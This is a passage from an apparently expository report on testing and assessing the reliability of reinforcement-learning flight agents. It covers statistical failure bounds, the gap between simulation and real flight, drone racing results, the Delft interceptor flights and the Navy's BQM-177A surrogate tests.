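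Few weapons need to meet a one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that makes faults more likely also protects the crew from the enemy. An air force might accept losing one cheap drone to a software fault in every 100 sorties, and 300 flights without such a loss would support a claim that the drone meets that standard. It would hardly accept attacks on friendly aircraft at the same rate, so testers have to count each kind of failure separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that combining false alarms and missed dangers in one record can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the record cautiously.

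Salako and Muhammad also describe a difficulty that applies to any flight with a safety pilot or an automatic monitor. If a car's monitor brakes and the car stays safe, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation. When a pilot takes over from an agent, the count of failures therefore depends partly on a model.

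### Why a million simulated fights do not carry over

A group of ordinary computers could run a million simulated engagements in days or weeks. If none ended in failure, the bound on the failure rate would fall to 3 in a million, but it would cover only failures in the simulator.

Call the agent's failure probability in the simulator S and its failure probability in the real world W. Then

W = S + (W − S) ≤ S + d

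where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world give to the same event, for any event one could name. After a million clean simulated runs, W is at most 0.000003 + d. If d is 2%, the real failure rate could be as high as 2.0003%. A billion more runs would remove the last few digits and leave the 2%.

Only real data can bound d, because simulated runs contain no information about how the world differs from the simulator. If the testers also have 100 live trials without a failure, these show that the real failure rate is at most about 3%, so the simulator can't understate it by more than about 3 percentage points. Adding that to the simulated rate gives a bound of about 3%, which the live trials already gave on their own. Bounding d for every event, not just failures, would take far more live data.

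Suppose an agent's radar briefly loses its target in one real engagement in 50, the simulator omits these dropouts, and the agent fails in half of them. It will fail in 1% of real engagements but can still have a perfect record over a million simulated ones. Twenty-one live flights would have a 19% chance of revealing the fault, and 100 would have a 63% chance.

Engineers usually try to get round this by comparing the simulator with flight data on measurable quantities, such as turn rates, and assuming that if it gets these right, it will get failures right too. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) attempts to formalise this reasoning for cars, but presents its example as only a first step. The assumption is much less safe for a learned agent than for an airframe. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence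 Enabled Systems* warns that machine-learning systems often change their behaviour chaotically when their inputs change slightly, and that no underlying theory lets testers infer how a system will behave between test points. Official accreditation of a simulator, a judgment that it is good enough for a stated use, doesn't supply the missing number either.

The same page still recommends more modelling and simulation. That makes sense if testers use simulation to find faults and get more out of each live trial, since simulation can do both even when d is unknown.

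### Getting more from each live run

Suppose testers fly 100 live engagements and measure how far each missile passes from its target. They then rerun every engagement in the simulator with the same starting positions, weather and opponent. If the simulator is any good, the engagements with large misses in the air will tend to have large misses in the simulator too. The testers also know the simulator's long-run average almost exactly from a million further runs over the same mix of conditions. They can therefore tell whether their 100 live engagements happened to be unusually easy or hard, and correct for it:

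corrected average = L − b(P − M)

Here L is the average of the live runs, P is the average of the simulated runs paired with them, and M is the simulator's long-run average. The number b is the average change in the live result for each unit of change in the simulated one.

Suppose the live misses average 12 metres, the paired simulated misses average 9, and the simulator's long-run average is 10. The live engagements were about a metre easier than usual by the simulator's measure. If b is 0.8, the correction adds 0.8 metres to the live average, giving 12.8 metres. The simulator understates the misses by about three metres, but this error doesn't carry over into the corrected average because the live runs set its overall level.

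The gain depends on the correlation r between the paired results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. If the live results have standard deviation σ and the simulated ones τ, the variance of the corrected average is

(σ² − 2brστ + b²τ²)/n

The variance of the corrected average is smallest when b = rσ/τ, where it equals (1 − r²)σ²/n, compared with σ²/n without the correction. A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the variance to 36%, so 100 live runs give as precise an average as about 278 runs would without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 133, and at 0.95 to more than 1,000.

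The testers have to estimate r from the same 100 pairs. Under the usual assumptions, a measured value of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.72 to 0.86, so the 100 runs might be worth about 205 to 390. High correlations are also harder to get when the opponent reacts, because a small difference in the first turn can make the live and simulated fights unfold differently, and the simulated result is then a poor predictor of the live one.

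The method does not work for the failures that matter most. If testers score each live trial as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and no live trial has failed, every live score is 0. Without variation in these scores, the correlation is undefined and the simulated runs provide no basis for choosing b. The testers still have only the bound of 3/n.

Pairing live runs with simulated ones would add little information even if a few live runs failed. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of live runs and 0.1% of simulated ones, and every failure in simulation is paired with a live failure. The correlation between live and simulated outcomes is then only about 0.31, so 100 paired live runs are about as informative as 111 unpaired ones. The testers could instead measure something that varies from flight to flight, such as the closest distance between two aircraft. Pairing would make their estimate of the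 average distance more precise, but the chance of a collision depends on the closest approaches, and a hundred flights contain hardly any of those.

### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also use the simulator to look for rare failures. In importance sampling, they make dangerous conditions more common than they really are and then give each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose a sensor dropout occurs in one engagement in 10,000 and the agent fails in half of those cases, so the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The testers instead make the dropout occur in half of their simulated runs. It is then 5,000 times as common as in real engagements, so they count each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. A thousand runs would produce about 250 failures, which count as 0.05 of a failure per thousand runs, or 1 in 20,000. Simulating the dropout at its real frequency would take about 6.7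 million runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

The estimate depends on the figure of one dropout in 10,000, which the testers had to supply. If dropouts really occur in one engagement in 100, the agent fails 100 times as often as they think. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods of this kind typically need fully specified prior assumptions, detailed failure data or validated models. The testers also need a good idea of which conditions cause failures. If the agent has another weakness that their altered conditions rarely trigger, they may underestimate the failure rate and still report a small margin of error.

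Adaptive stress testing requires less advance knowledge of the danger. A second program learns, often by reinforcement learning, to make the agent fail. At each step it chooses disturbances such as a gust, a sensor error or an opponent's move. It is rewarded when the agent fails and penalized for each improbable disturbance, so it looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to failure. It might find that two small radar errors during a climbing turn can send the agent towards the ground.

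A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail in the simulator. It may not fail in reality, because the search program, like an agent in training, is rewarded for exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Engineers can check by repeating the sequence on a hardware rig or in the air at a safe height. Searching for failures is probably the best use of a million simulated runs, since one confirmed failure gives engineers something to fix. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one and could not have found any that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

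### Test points are not independent

The bound of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent, but 100 test points may come from only a handful of flights. All the points in one flight share the aircraft, the weather, the sensor calibration and usually the opponent. If the agent copes with one head-on pass, it will probably cope with the next one in the same flight.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a formula that shows how much this matters. Let x be the long-run probability of failure and λ (lambda) the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. The probability of n successes in a row is

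(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is 1, it is 1 − x however large n is, because the first trial determines the result of all the others. A hundred clean points then provide no more evidence than one. When λ is 0.9, 100 clean points give a 95% bound of about 22%, compared with 3% for independent points.

Salako and Zhao also found that more clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. They considered an assessor who starts with a 5% suspicion that successes come in clusters. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. A mediocre system would be very unlikely to pass an enormous number of independent tests, so after a perfect record of that length the assessor starts to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the means of detecting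 failures wasn't working. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor has some reason to believe that the software contains no faults. Engineers might be able to argue that for a short, simple program, but hardly for a large neural network.

Simulated runs can avoid some of these links, because a computer can draw new starting conditions for every run. But all runs share the simulator's errors.

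### A software change breaks the count

A clean trial record applies only to the software version that was tested. If engineers change the agent after the 100th trial, the new version has not been tested at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the same version was tested, and it requires some road testing of every new version. A team that updates its agent between flights could complete 21 flights with only one trial of the latest version.

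Assessors can't assume that a change to the software did no harm, even though most changes are meant to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They see only one way to gain high confidence in a repair, which is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The problem is probably worse with a learned agent. An engineer who corrects one line of an ordinary program can often say which functions it affects, but retraining may alter every number in a neural network and therefore its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change.

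Reliability growth models are meant to keep earlier test results useful after a system changes. They fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers find and repair faults, then extend the curve to the latest version. Further testing soon brings smaller gains, because engineers find the frequent faults early and the remaining ones seldom occur. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

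Butler and Finelli tried extending such a curve to the reliability that airliners need. In one experimental program, removing the first few faults cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. The curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults in all, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Growth models are more useful for modest goals. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied them to data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months in which the company kept updating the software. They recommend using the models to help plan tests.

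### Adding what testers already know

The strongest reply to these pessimistic calculations is that testers seldom start from ignorance. They know how engineers built the system, what earlier versions did and what analysis has shown. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for different failure rates before the trials, and update it with the results. But an overly optimistic prior can make the updated estimate too optimistic.

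Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), reduces this danger. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Suppose engineers can justify 80% confidence, before any trials, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and they want 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. The method puts the remaining 20% of the probability just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable agent is most likely to pass the trials. The engineers then need about 1,730 trials without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula. If they could justify only 50% confidence at the start, they would need about 3,270.

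The saving therefore comes from the 80%, and someone has to justify that figure. Littlewood and Strigini had already illustrated this problem with an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets the million-hour target before testing begins.

A more recent paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), applies the method to a self-driving car that has operated safely through autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the second period is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios completed safely can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because the assessor's starting assumptions limit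 how high it can go. The paper assumes the software stays the same and leaves updates to future work.

In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report developing Bayesian methods that combine contractor tests, developmental tests, simulation and operational tests so that weapons can reach the field sooner. Combining results is sensible, but the answer can depend almost entirely on how much weight the analyst gives the simulated trials. One common approach counts each simulated trial as a fraction of a live one. If that fraction is 1 in 1,000, a million clean simulated fights count as 1,000 live ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate from 100 clean live trials falls from 3% to about 0.3%. If the fraction is 1 in 100,000, the million fights count as only ten, and the bound barely changes. Live data can help to choose the fraction for common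 events, but for a failure that nobody has seen, the choice remains a matter of judgment.

### An enemy chooses the conditions

Calculating reliability from a count of trials assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini state that test cases must be statistically representative of what the software will meet in operation, because the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Military testers have no figures for the next war comparable to a car company's measurements of how often it rains, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

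Suppose an agent fails only when an opponent makes a particular sequence of three turns, which happens by chance in one fight in a million. The agent would score very well in random testing. But an enemy who discovered the sequence could use it in every fight, raising the failure rate to nearly 100%. Against such an enemy, the average failure rate matters less than the failure rate in the worst conditions the enemy can create. Random trials can't put a useful limit on that rate, because those conditions may be a tiny part of what the testers sample.

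The assumption that a new setting is "no worse" than the old one is also hard to defend in war. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues can support this assumption with weather statistics and traffic counts, but an enemy who studies a weapon will try to make the next setting worse for it.

The enemy is also limited, because it probably lacks a copy of the agent to practise against, gets few attempts, and may lose an aircraft in each one. But an opponent can learn something from even a few attempts, as the human pilot seems to have done in the AlphaDogfight match.

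Testers can imitate a capable enemy by freezing the agent and training new opponents solely to beat it. They should also give some of these opponents the agent's software, since an enemy might capture or steal it. If an opponent learns to win reliably in the simulator, the testers have found a weakness in the agent there and can try to reproduce it in the air. If none does, the result covers only the training methods and simulated manoeuvres those opponents could use.

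## Transfer experiments, ground rigs and stand-in aircraft

Engineers move agents out of the simulator in small steps because an error found on a three-kilogram drone costs far less than one found on a fighter. They fly the agents on small drones, connect them to real flight computers on the ground, and put them aboard stand-in aircraft.

### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

An agent may behave differently in flight than in simulation because the simulated aerodynamics are wrong. A simulator calculates lift and drag from coefficients that someone has to measure or estimate. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) reports measurements of these coefficients for a small propeller aircraft, including the rate at which lift grows as the wing tilts up against the airflow. The estimate of that rate was 1.34 from the first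 flight, and 3.11 and 2.85 from the next two. The first estimate probably differs because the autopilot only estimated the tilt on that flight, while a wind vane measured it on the others. An agent trained with the first figure would get more than twice as much extra lift from each degree of tilt in flight as it had in training.

Delay causes errors even when the simulated aerodynamics are accurate. Camera software takes time to find a target in an image, up to 0.06 seconds in the interceptor's simulator. In 0.06 seconds, an aircraft rotating at two radians per second turns by about 7 degrees. If the agent combines the old image with the aircraft's new attitude, its estimate of the position of a target 50 metres away will be wrong by about six metres.

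Motors and control surfaces also have limits that change in use. As a racing drone's battery drains, its voltage falls and the same command turns the propellers more slowly. Late in a race, an agent that has flown only with a full battery may enter a turn too fast to complete it. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a racing drone to estimate the highest motor speed still available and adjust its path in flight.

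Sensor noise is easy to simulate badly, for example by giving each camera frame its own random error. Such errors largely cancel over a second or so, whereas real errors tend to persist. A drone that estimates its position by tracking features in camera images can lose them when the images blur at high speed, and its estimate then drifts steadily away from its true position. Target detectors also fail for long stretches. The interceptor's detector once lost its target for at least 1.7 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second covers about 42 metres.

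An agent trained in a simulator without weather can learn to treat airspeed and ground speed as the same thing. In a 10-metre-per-second crosswind, an aircraft that holds its heading for five seconds drifts 50 metres to one side. Similarly, a detector trained under one kind of lighting may miss the same object under another.

Finally, opponents may behave unlike those in training. The interceptor's simulated targets moved at a constant velocity or acceleration, and most were fairly slow. When van Hamersveld and colleagues tested the agent in simulation against a target flying straight at 20 metres per second, it intercepted the target 70.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a simple rule that always steers towards the target.

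### Four remedies

Domain randomisation accepts that the simulator is wrong and trains the agent in many versions of it. Before each episode, the training program draws new values for quantities such as mass, drag and delay. The agent doesn't receive these values, so it has to find a way of flying that works reasonably well with all of them. If θ stands for one set of values and G(θ) for the agent's return in a simulator that uses them, training maximises

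the average of G(θ) over values of θ between θ₀(1 − δ) and θ₀(1 + δ)

where θ₀ is the engineers' best estimate and δ sets the width of the range. The interceptor's designers raised δ from zero to 30% as training progressed. They used a lift coefficient of 2.90, so a 30% range runs from 2.03 to 3.77. That covers the estimates from the second and third flights but not the one from the first.

Engineers can randomise images in the same way. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Drone Racing*, varied the lighting and the appearance of the gates in simulation, and their drone then flew through real gates without further training. Randomisation makes an agent more cautious, since one that must also cope with a heavy, sluggish aircraft will not get the most out of a light one. It also protects only against errors in quantities that the engineers thought to vary.

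Another remedy is to fit the simulator to flight data. The pilot moves each control separately while instruments record the aircraft's response. Engineers then write the measured forces as

z = Xθ + v

where z holds the measured forces, X the recorded speeds, angles and control positions, θ the unknown coefficients, and v whatever the model fails to explain. They choose the θ that makes the sum of the squared errors in v as small as possible, and check it against a flight that they did not use for the fit. For the interceptor, the fit to the third flight scored 0.80 for lift, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.11 for sideways force. The estimated effect of the rudder on sideways force even changed sign between flights. The designers judged the model good enough and relied on randomisation to cover its errors. Varying a coefficient by 30% can't correct a wrong sign, however.

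Engineers can also keep a simple model and learn a correction to it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this with about 50 seconds of real flight. They first trained an agent in simulation for 100 million steps. They then flew it round the track while external cameras recorded the drone's true position, and calculated the difference between the accelerations they measured and those the simulator predicted. In the corrected simulator,

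acceleration = simulated acceleration + r(s, c)

where s is the drone's state, c is the commanded thrust, and r is the average difference at the five most similar moments in the recording. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position varied from run to run, so the group used a statistical model that could generate many plausible patterns of drift. Another 20 million training steps in the corrected simulator completed the process. A second round of flying and correction changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

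This correction is precise because it is narrow. It describes one type of drone, with one set of sensors, on one track.

The last remedy is to give the agent less to control. The racing agent chose a total thrust and three rates of rotation, and a conventional controller turned these into motor commands. Suppose the agent commands a roll rate of 100 degrees per second and a weak motor delivers only 90. The controller measures the shortfall and increases the motor command, so the agent doesn't have to correct for the weak motor. This works only within the aircraft's physical limits and with controller settings that suit the aircraft, as Sun and Tan's simulations showed.

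These remedies are often combined, and the published comparisons don't establish which matters most. Kaufmann and colleagues report that an agent trained with randomisation alone could not complete a lap in a more realistic simulator, but their own agent could. They acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only their agent had learned from flight data. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensor errors, those methods got further around the track but still didn't finish it reliably.

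### Drone racing

Kaufmann's system, Swift, raced three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, but Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the pilots. However, its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as theirs.

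Swift's ten losses are more informative about transfer than its wins. Four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two the human pilot was simply faster. The agent received no information about its opponent, so it did not slow down when it had a safe lead. It had also never trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots sometimes hit something at full speed and kept flying.

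Swift's designers had flown and measured on the track before the races, but a later drone, MonoRace from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi on a track its designers did not control, according to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. It carried one camera, and Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former world champions. The designers trained its control network in a fast physics simulator without images, because separate software estimated the drone's position from the camera. UA.News' *MonoRace drone outruns former world champions in Abu Dhabi* reports that they varied weight, voltage, drag, sensor noise and the condition of the propellers during training. This kind of randomisation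 can therefore contribute to very good real performance, although it did poorly in Kaufmann's comparison.

A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next championship, in January 2026, beating the fastest autonomous drone by five races to four after it hit a gate in the last race. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* quotes a researcher from the losing team, who said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the cameras and that turbulence from a nearby drone could make hers lose control. In a race among four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spun off course, and only one finished cleanly. The organisers' account, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), emphasises that the drone that lost to Kim set the fastest lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds.

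These races are strong evidence that an agent trained in simulation can control a real aircraft near its physical limits, but much weaker evidence about combat. The gates stand still and look alike, and no one tries to disguise them. Another drone in the same airspace was enough to cause crashes, even though it was only trying to win the race.

### The fixed-wing interceptor

The Delft interceptor is closer to a weapon. It is intended to target long-range attack drones such as the Shahed, and its agent controls the control surfaces directly, without a conventional controller in between. The university funded the project with Dremian, which supplied the target-detection software.

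The aircraft is a modified hobby model that weighs 2.9 kilograms and has a wingspan of 1.7 metres. A camera in its nose sends images to the detection software, which draws a box around anything it takes for a drone. A program then estimates the distance to the target as

distance = 1,108 × assumed wingspan ÷ width of the box

with the wingspan in metres and the box in pixels. A 1.7-metre target at 50 metres is about 38 pixels wide, and an error of three pixels changes the estimate by about four metres. The assumed wingspan is always 1.7 metres, so a bird with half-metre wings 15 metres away would appear to be a drone at about 50 metres.

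The estimates then pass through a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's motion and corrects the prediction whenever a new detection arrives. When none arrives, the filter continues on the prediction alone. The agent, a single neural network, receives the filter's output and the interceptor's speed, attitude and control positions. It sets the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder up to 50 times a second.

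The designers trained the agent with PPO, described earlier, in increasingly difficult stages. It moved up a stage when it intercepted 75% of its targets. The designers trained more than 120 agents during the project and report only on the one that succeeded in flight. They don't say how many others flew, so the results show that transfer is possible but not how often an agent trained this way would achieve it.

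They also compared the agent in simulation with two standard guidance rules: pure pursuit, which steers straight at the target, and proportional navigation, which turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. Against strongly manoeuvring targets, the agent intercepted 78% of the time, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. The designers had tuned the autopilot behind the two rules by hand. They never flew either rule, so the agent's advantage has been shown only in simulation.

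#### From failed flights to virtual targets

The first flights, at Valkenburg airfield, went badly. The pilot had to line the interceptor up behind a moving aircraft before handing over control, and the target was hard to keep in view. The detection software performed poorly against a cluttered background, particularly with a thin aircraft seen from behind. When an attempt failed, the team couldn't tell whether the agent had flown badly or had received bad information.

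The researchers used a simulated target to test the rest of the interceptor separately from its camera and detection software. A program took a set of coordinates, calculated where a 1.7-metre aircraft at that point would appear in the camera image, and sent the resulting bounding box to the Kalman filter. The interceptor flew towards the simulated target in real wind, and if it missed, the camera and detection software could not be the cause.

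Some early failures came from the data the agent received, not from aerodynamics. The onboard programs sent data 10 to 20 times a second, but the agent had trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. An earlier design also gave the agent the time since the start of the engagement. In training, episodes lasted at most 45 seconds, so this number never went higher. In flight, the program ran continuously while the pilot switched its authority on and off, so the number grew far beyond its range in training and the agent behaved unpredictably. The designers removed this input.

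| Target | Source of the box | Engagements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, virtual | Calculated from coordinates | 6 | The aircraft passed through the target in 5, twice just after the pilot had taken over; it turned away in 1 |
| Moving at 8 m/s, virtual | Calculated from coordinates | 8 | 4 passes within 3 metres, 2 misses, 2 aborted attempts |
| Real aircraft | Camera and detection software | 6 | 3 judged to be interceptions, 3 failures |

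In the stationary tests, the agent was in control all the way to the target in only three engagements. In the one clear failure, it turned away about 70 metres from the target. The team suspects a bad estimate from the filter, but did not record the filter's output on that flight.

The closest pass at a moving virtual target came within 0.3 metres, and the two misses were by 5.6 and 7.3 metres. The pilot aborted the other two attempts because the interceptor was steering away, probably after the filter had again estimated an unreasonable distance. The virtual target therefore removed the camera from the test but not all of perception, because the agent still received the box's information through the filter. With four successes in eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 16% to 84%.

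The flights also differed from training in that training episodes ended as soon as the interceptor reached its target. In the air, the interceptor kept flying after it passed the virtual target, and the agent turned sharply to bring the target back into view. This matters little for the intended use, because an armed interceptor would have exploded by then, but it matters more for a test crew on the ground.

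#### Six attempts at a real target

The real target was a second aircraft of the same type, which flew a rectangle at a height of 90 metres while its pilot tried to dodge. A human aimed the interceptor and switched the agent on after the camera had detected something. In the first engagement, the camera had detected a bird or another aircraft, which the operators also mistook for the target. The agent kept flying normally for seconds after the detection faded, relying on the filter's prediction. This helps when a real target disappears briefly, as it did in a later, successful engagement, but it also keeps the interceptor chasing a false target.

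The designers had defined an interception as a pass within three metres, and whether the three successes met that definition depends on how the distance is measured. The target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after take-off, so the designers estimated the distances from video, at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft probably came closer than this, because the interceptor flew underneath the target in two cases and the pilots took over to prevent a collision in all three. The filter's last estimates were 3, 4 and 6 metres, but they are hardly independent confirmation, because they relied on the same camera and assumed wingspan. The flights show convincingly that the agent could chase a real aircraft to within a few metres, but not that it would have destroyed the aircraft.

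#### The rudder and the physics error

Throughout the flights, as in simulation, the agent swung the rudder back and forth so strongly that the aircraft visibly yawed, even with its wings level. The swings grew almost in proportion to the target's estimated distance. When the team fed the agent a false distance, the swings scaled with that distance instead.

The designers tested several explanations for the weaving. If the agent were weaving to judge distance better, it should have stopped when given a perfect camera, but it continued. If it were using the yaw as an air brake, the aircraft should have flown more slowly, but its speed was about the same. When they gave the rudder to a conventional damper instead, the interception rate hardly fell. They suspected that the movement earned part of the reward but could not confirm it. Close agreement between simulation and flight therefore does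 not mean that anyone understands the agent's behaviour. Here the simulator reproduced the weaving faithfully, so comparing simulation with flight could not have explained it.

After the flights, the team found that the training simulator had confused acceleration relative to the ground with acceleration relative to the aircraft, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The designers reasonably take the successful flights as evidence that their agent was robust, but the error also happened to be in the less harmful direction. An agent that has learned to turn a less responsive aircraft will probably manage a more responsive one, while an agent trained on an aircraft that turned too easily might have stalled or missed.

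The 20 engagements did not expose this large error in the simulator's physics, and at least half of those against each kind of target succeeded. A flight can therefore succeed even when the simulator is wrong, although people running staged tests often treat success as confirmation of the simulator.

The interceptor's top speed is about 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), so it could not catch a Shahed-type drone from behind. Its designers say such drones fly at over 250 kilometres per hour, at heights of one to two kilometres. No flight test has compared agents trained with and without 30% randomisation, so the contribution of randomisation to the result is unknown. The agent also can't find a target by itself or distinguish one from a bird.

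### What ground rigs catch and miss

The team could have found the wrong data rate on the ground. In a software-in-the-loop test, engineers can pause the flight programs, inspect every message and repeat a run exactly. A hardware-in-the-loop rig adds the real flight computer. The simulator calculates the aircraft's position and sends the computer the signals that the aircraft's sensors would have produced. The computer responds with commands, the simulator uses them to update the aircraft's position, and the cycle repeats.

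Such a rig must run in real time because the flight computer's clock can't be sped up. If each engagement takes five minutes, one rig can complete at most 288 a day. This makes rigs a poor way to estimate the rate of rare tactical failures, so engineers use them mainly to look for three kinds of fault.

The first is timing. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If the computer usually needs 15 milliseconds but takes 60 for one decision in a thousand, the agent will act on outdated information about once every 20 seconds. A fast simulation that waits for each decision would never show this problem.

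Rigs also expose mismatched interfaces. One program may send an angle in degrees to another that reads it as radians, or the two may use opposite signs for a left turn. Each program can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with the other. A rig would have caught the Delft team's ever-growing clock, a subtler fault, only if the testers had left the software running for several minutes before switching the agent on, as the pilots did in the air.

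Finally, testers can create faults on purpose. They can cut the radio link, freeze a sensor at its last reading or restart a computer mid-turn, then check that the aircraft levels out or flies home. Doing this in the air would risk the aircraft each time.

A rig's weakness is that part of it is still a simulation. If the engineers had connected the interceptor's computer to the training simulator, the simulated aircraft would have turned as sluggishly as before and everything would have seemed consistent. Rigs also leave out vibration, engine heat, glare and radio interference unless someone adds them.

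Researchers can reverse the arrangement by flying a real aircraft with simulated sensors. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), a real drone flew a figure-of-eight track while its agent received computer-generated images. The drone's path closely matched the simulated one, which is good evidence that the simulator modelled the drone's motion accurately. The test did not show whether the agent could interpret a real camera's images. The Delft team's virtual target had the same strength and limitation.

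### The Navy's BQM-177A flights

The US Navy used this kind of mixture on a much larger scale in 2025. In August 2024 it had hired Shield AI to install the company's Hivemind software on the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone that normally imitates an anti-ship cruise missile for ships' crews to practise against. The modified drone was meant to stand in for future uncrewed combat aircraft.

Two of the drones flew at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California on 5 August 2025. According to Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025), one tested a new layer of flight software called Advanced Vehicle Control Laws, and the other added some autonomous behaviours. The control laws, installed by the drone's manufacturer, Kratos, are an example of the inner controller described above. They turn a high-level command into continuous movements of the flight controls.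 Testing them first made sense because, without that test, engineers would not have known which layer was at fault if the aircraft later flew badly under Hivemind.

The second event, on 11 December, tested a mission. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a live-virtual-constructive test with two real BQM-177As under Hivemind's control, a virtual F/A-18 fighter and two simulated enemy aircraft. The F/A-18 led the drones and ordered them to defend patrol areas. When the simulated enemies moved towards those areas, the drones responded as ordered.

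The real parts of this test were the two airframes, their engines, the air, the onboard computers and the radio links. The drones had to stay in the air, keep track of each other and carry out orders from a distant leader over a real network. A mistake in any of these tasks could have caused a real crash, so the result carries some weight. A Navy official said the test was also the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond its remote operator's visual range.

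The enemies existed only as data, so they reflected no radar energy, left no turbulence and could not collide with anything. The drones presumably received the enemies' positions over the network, since sensors could not detect them. Such data can be unrealistically clean, because it has none of the gaps and false detections of a real sensor. It can also introduce errors. If a simulated enemy flies at 250 metres per second and its position arrives 0.2 seconds late, it will appear 50 metres behind where it should be. Testers need to know the size of such delays before they can attribute a poor interception to the agent.

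Neither of the Navy's accounts gives the number of runs or failures, or the standard for success. NAVAIR states that the approach "validates that surrogate platforms accelerate the autonomy testing cycle", but its release doesn't compare the approach with any other. The more modest case for it is persuasive on its own. A captain who manages the programme told Naval Aviation News that mixing virtual aircraft with cheap live ones costs a fraction of a full live exercise, and that the Navy can practise such missions before the intended aircraft exist.

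### Other stand-in aircraft

A surrogate's usefulness in testing depends partly on how closely it flies like the aircraft it replaces. If mission software orders a level turn with a 60-degree bank, a small jet flying at 150 metres per second turns with a radius of about 1.3 kilometres, while a larger one at 250 metres per second needs about 3.7 kilometres. A patrol route or interception that works for the small jet may therefore take the larger one outside its area or past its target. Surrogates are better for testing things that stay the same between aircraft, such as message formats, the operator's controls and the response to a lost radio link.

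Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests* relays Shield AI's claim that it installed its Hivemind software on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, in 12 weeks, beginning in late November 2024. Government restrictions initially kept the company's engineers from using a simulator of the aircraft's motion, so they started from the standard interface, A-GRA. The engineers say that once they reached General Atomics' laboratory, they connected the software and refined it with the proper simulator in a day. They also ran software- and hardware-in-the-loop checks of the safety functions.

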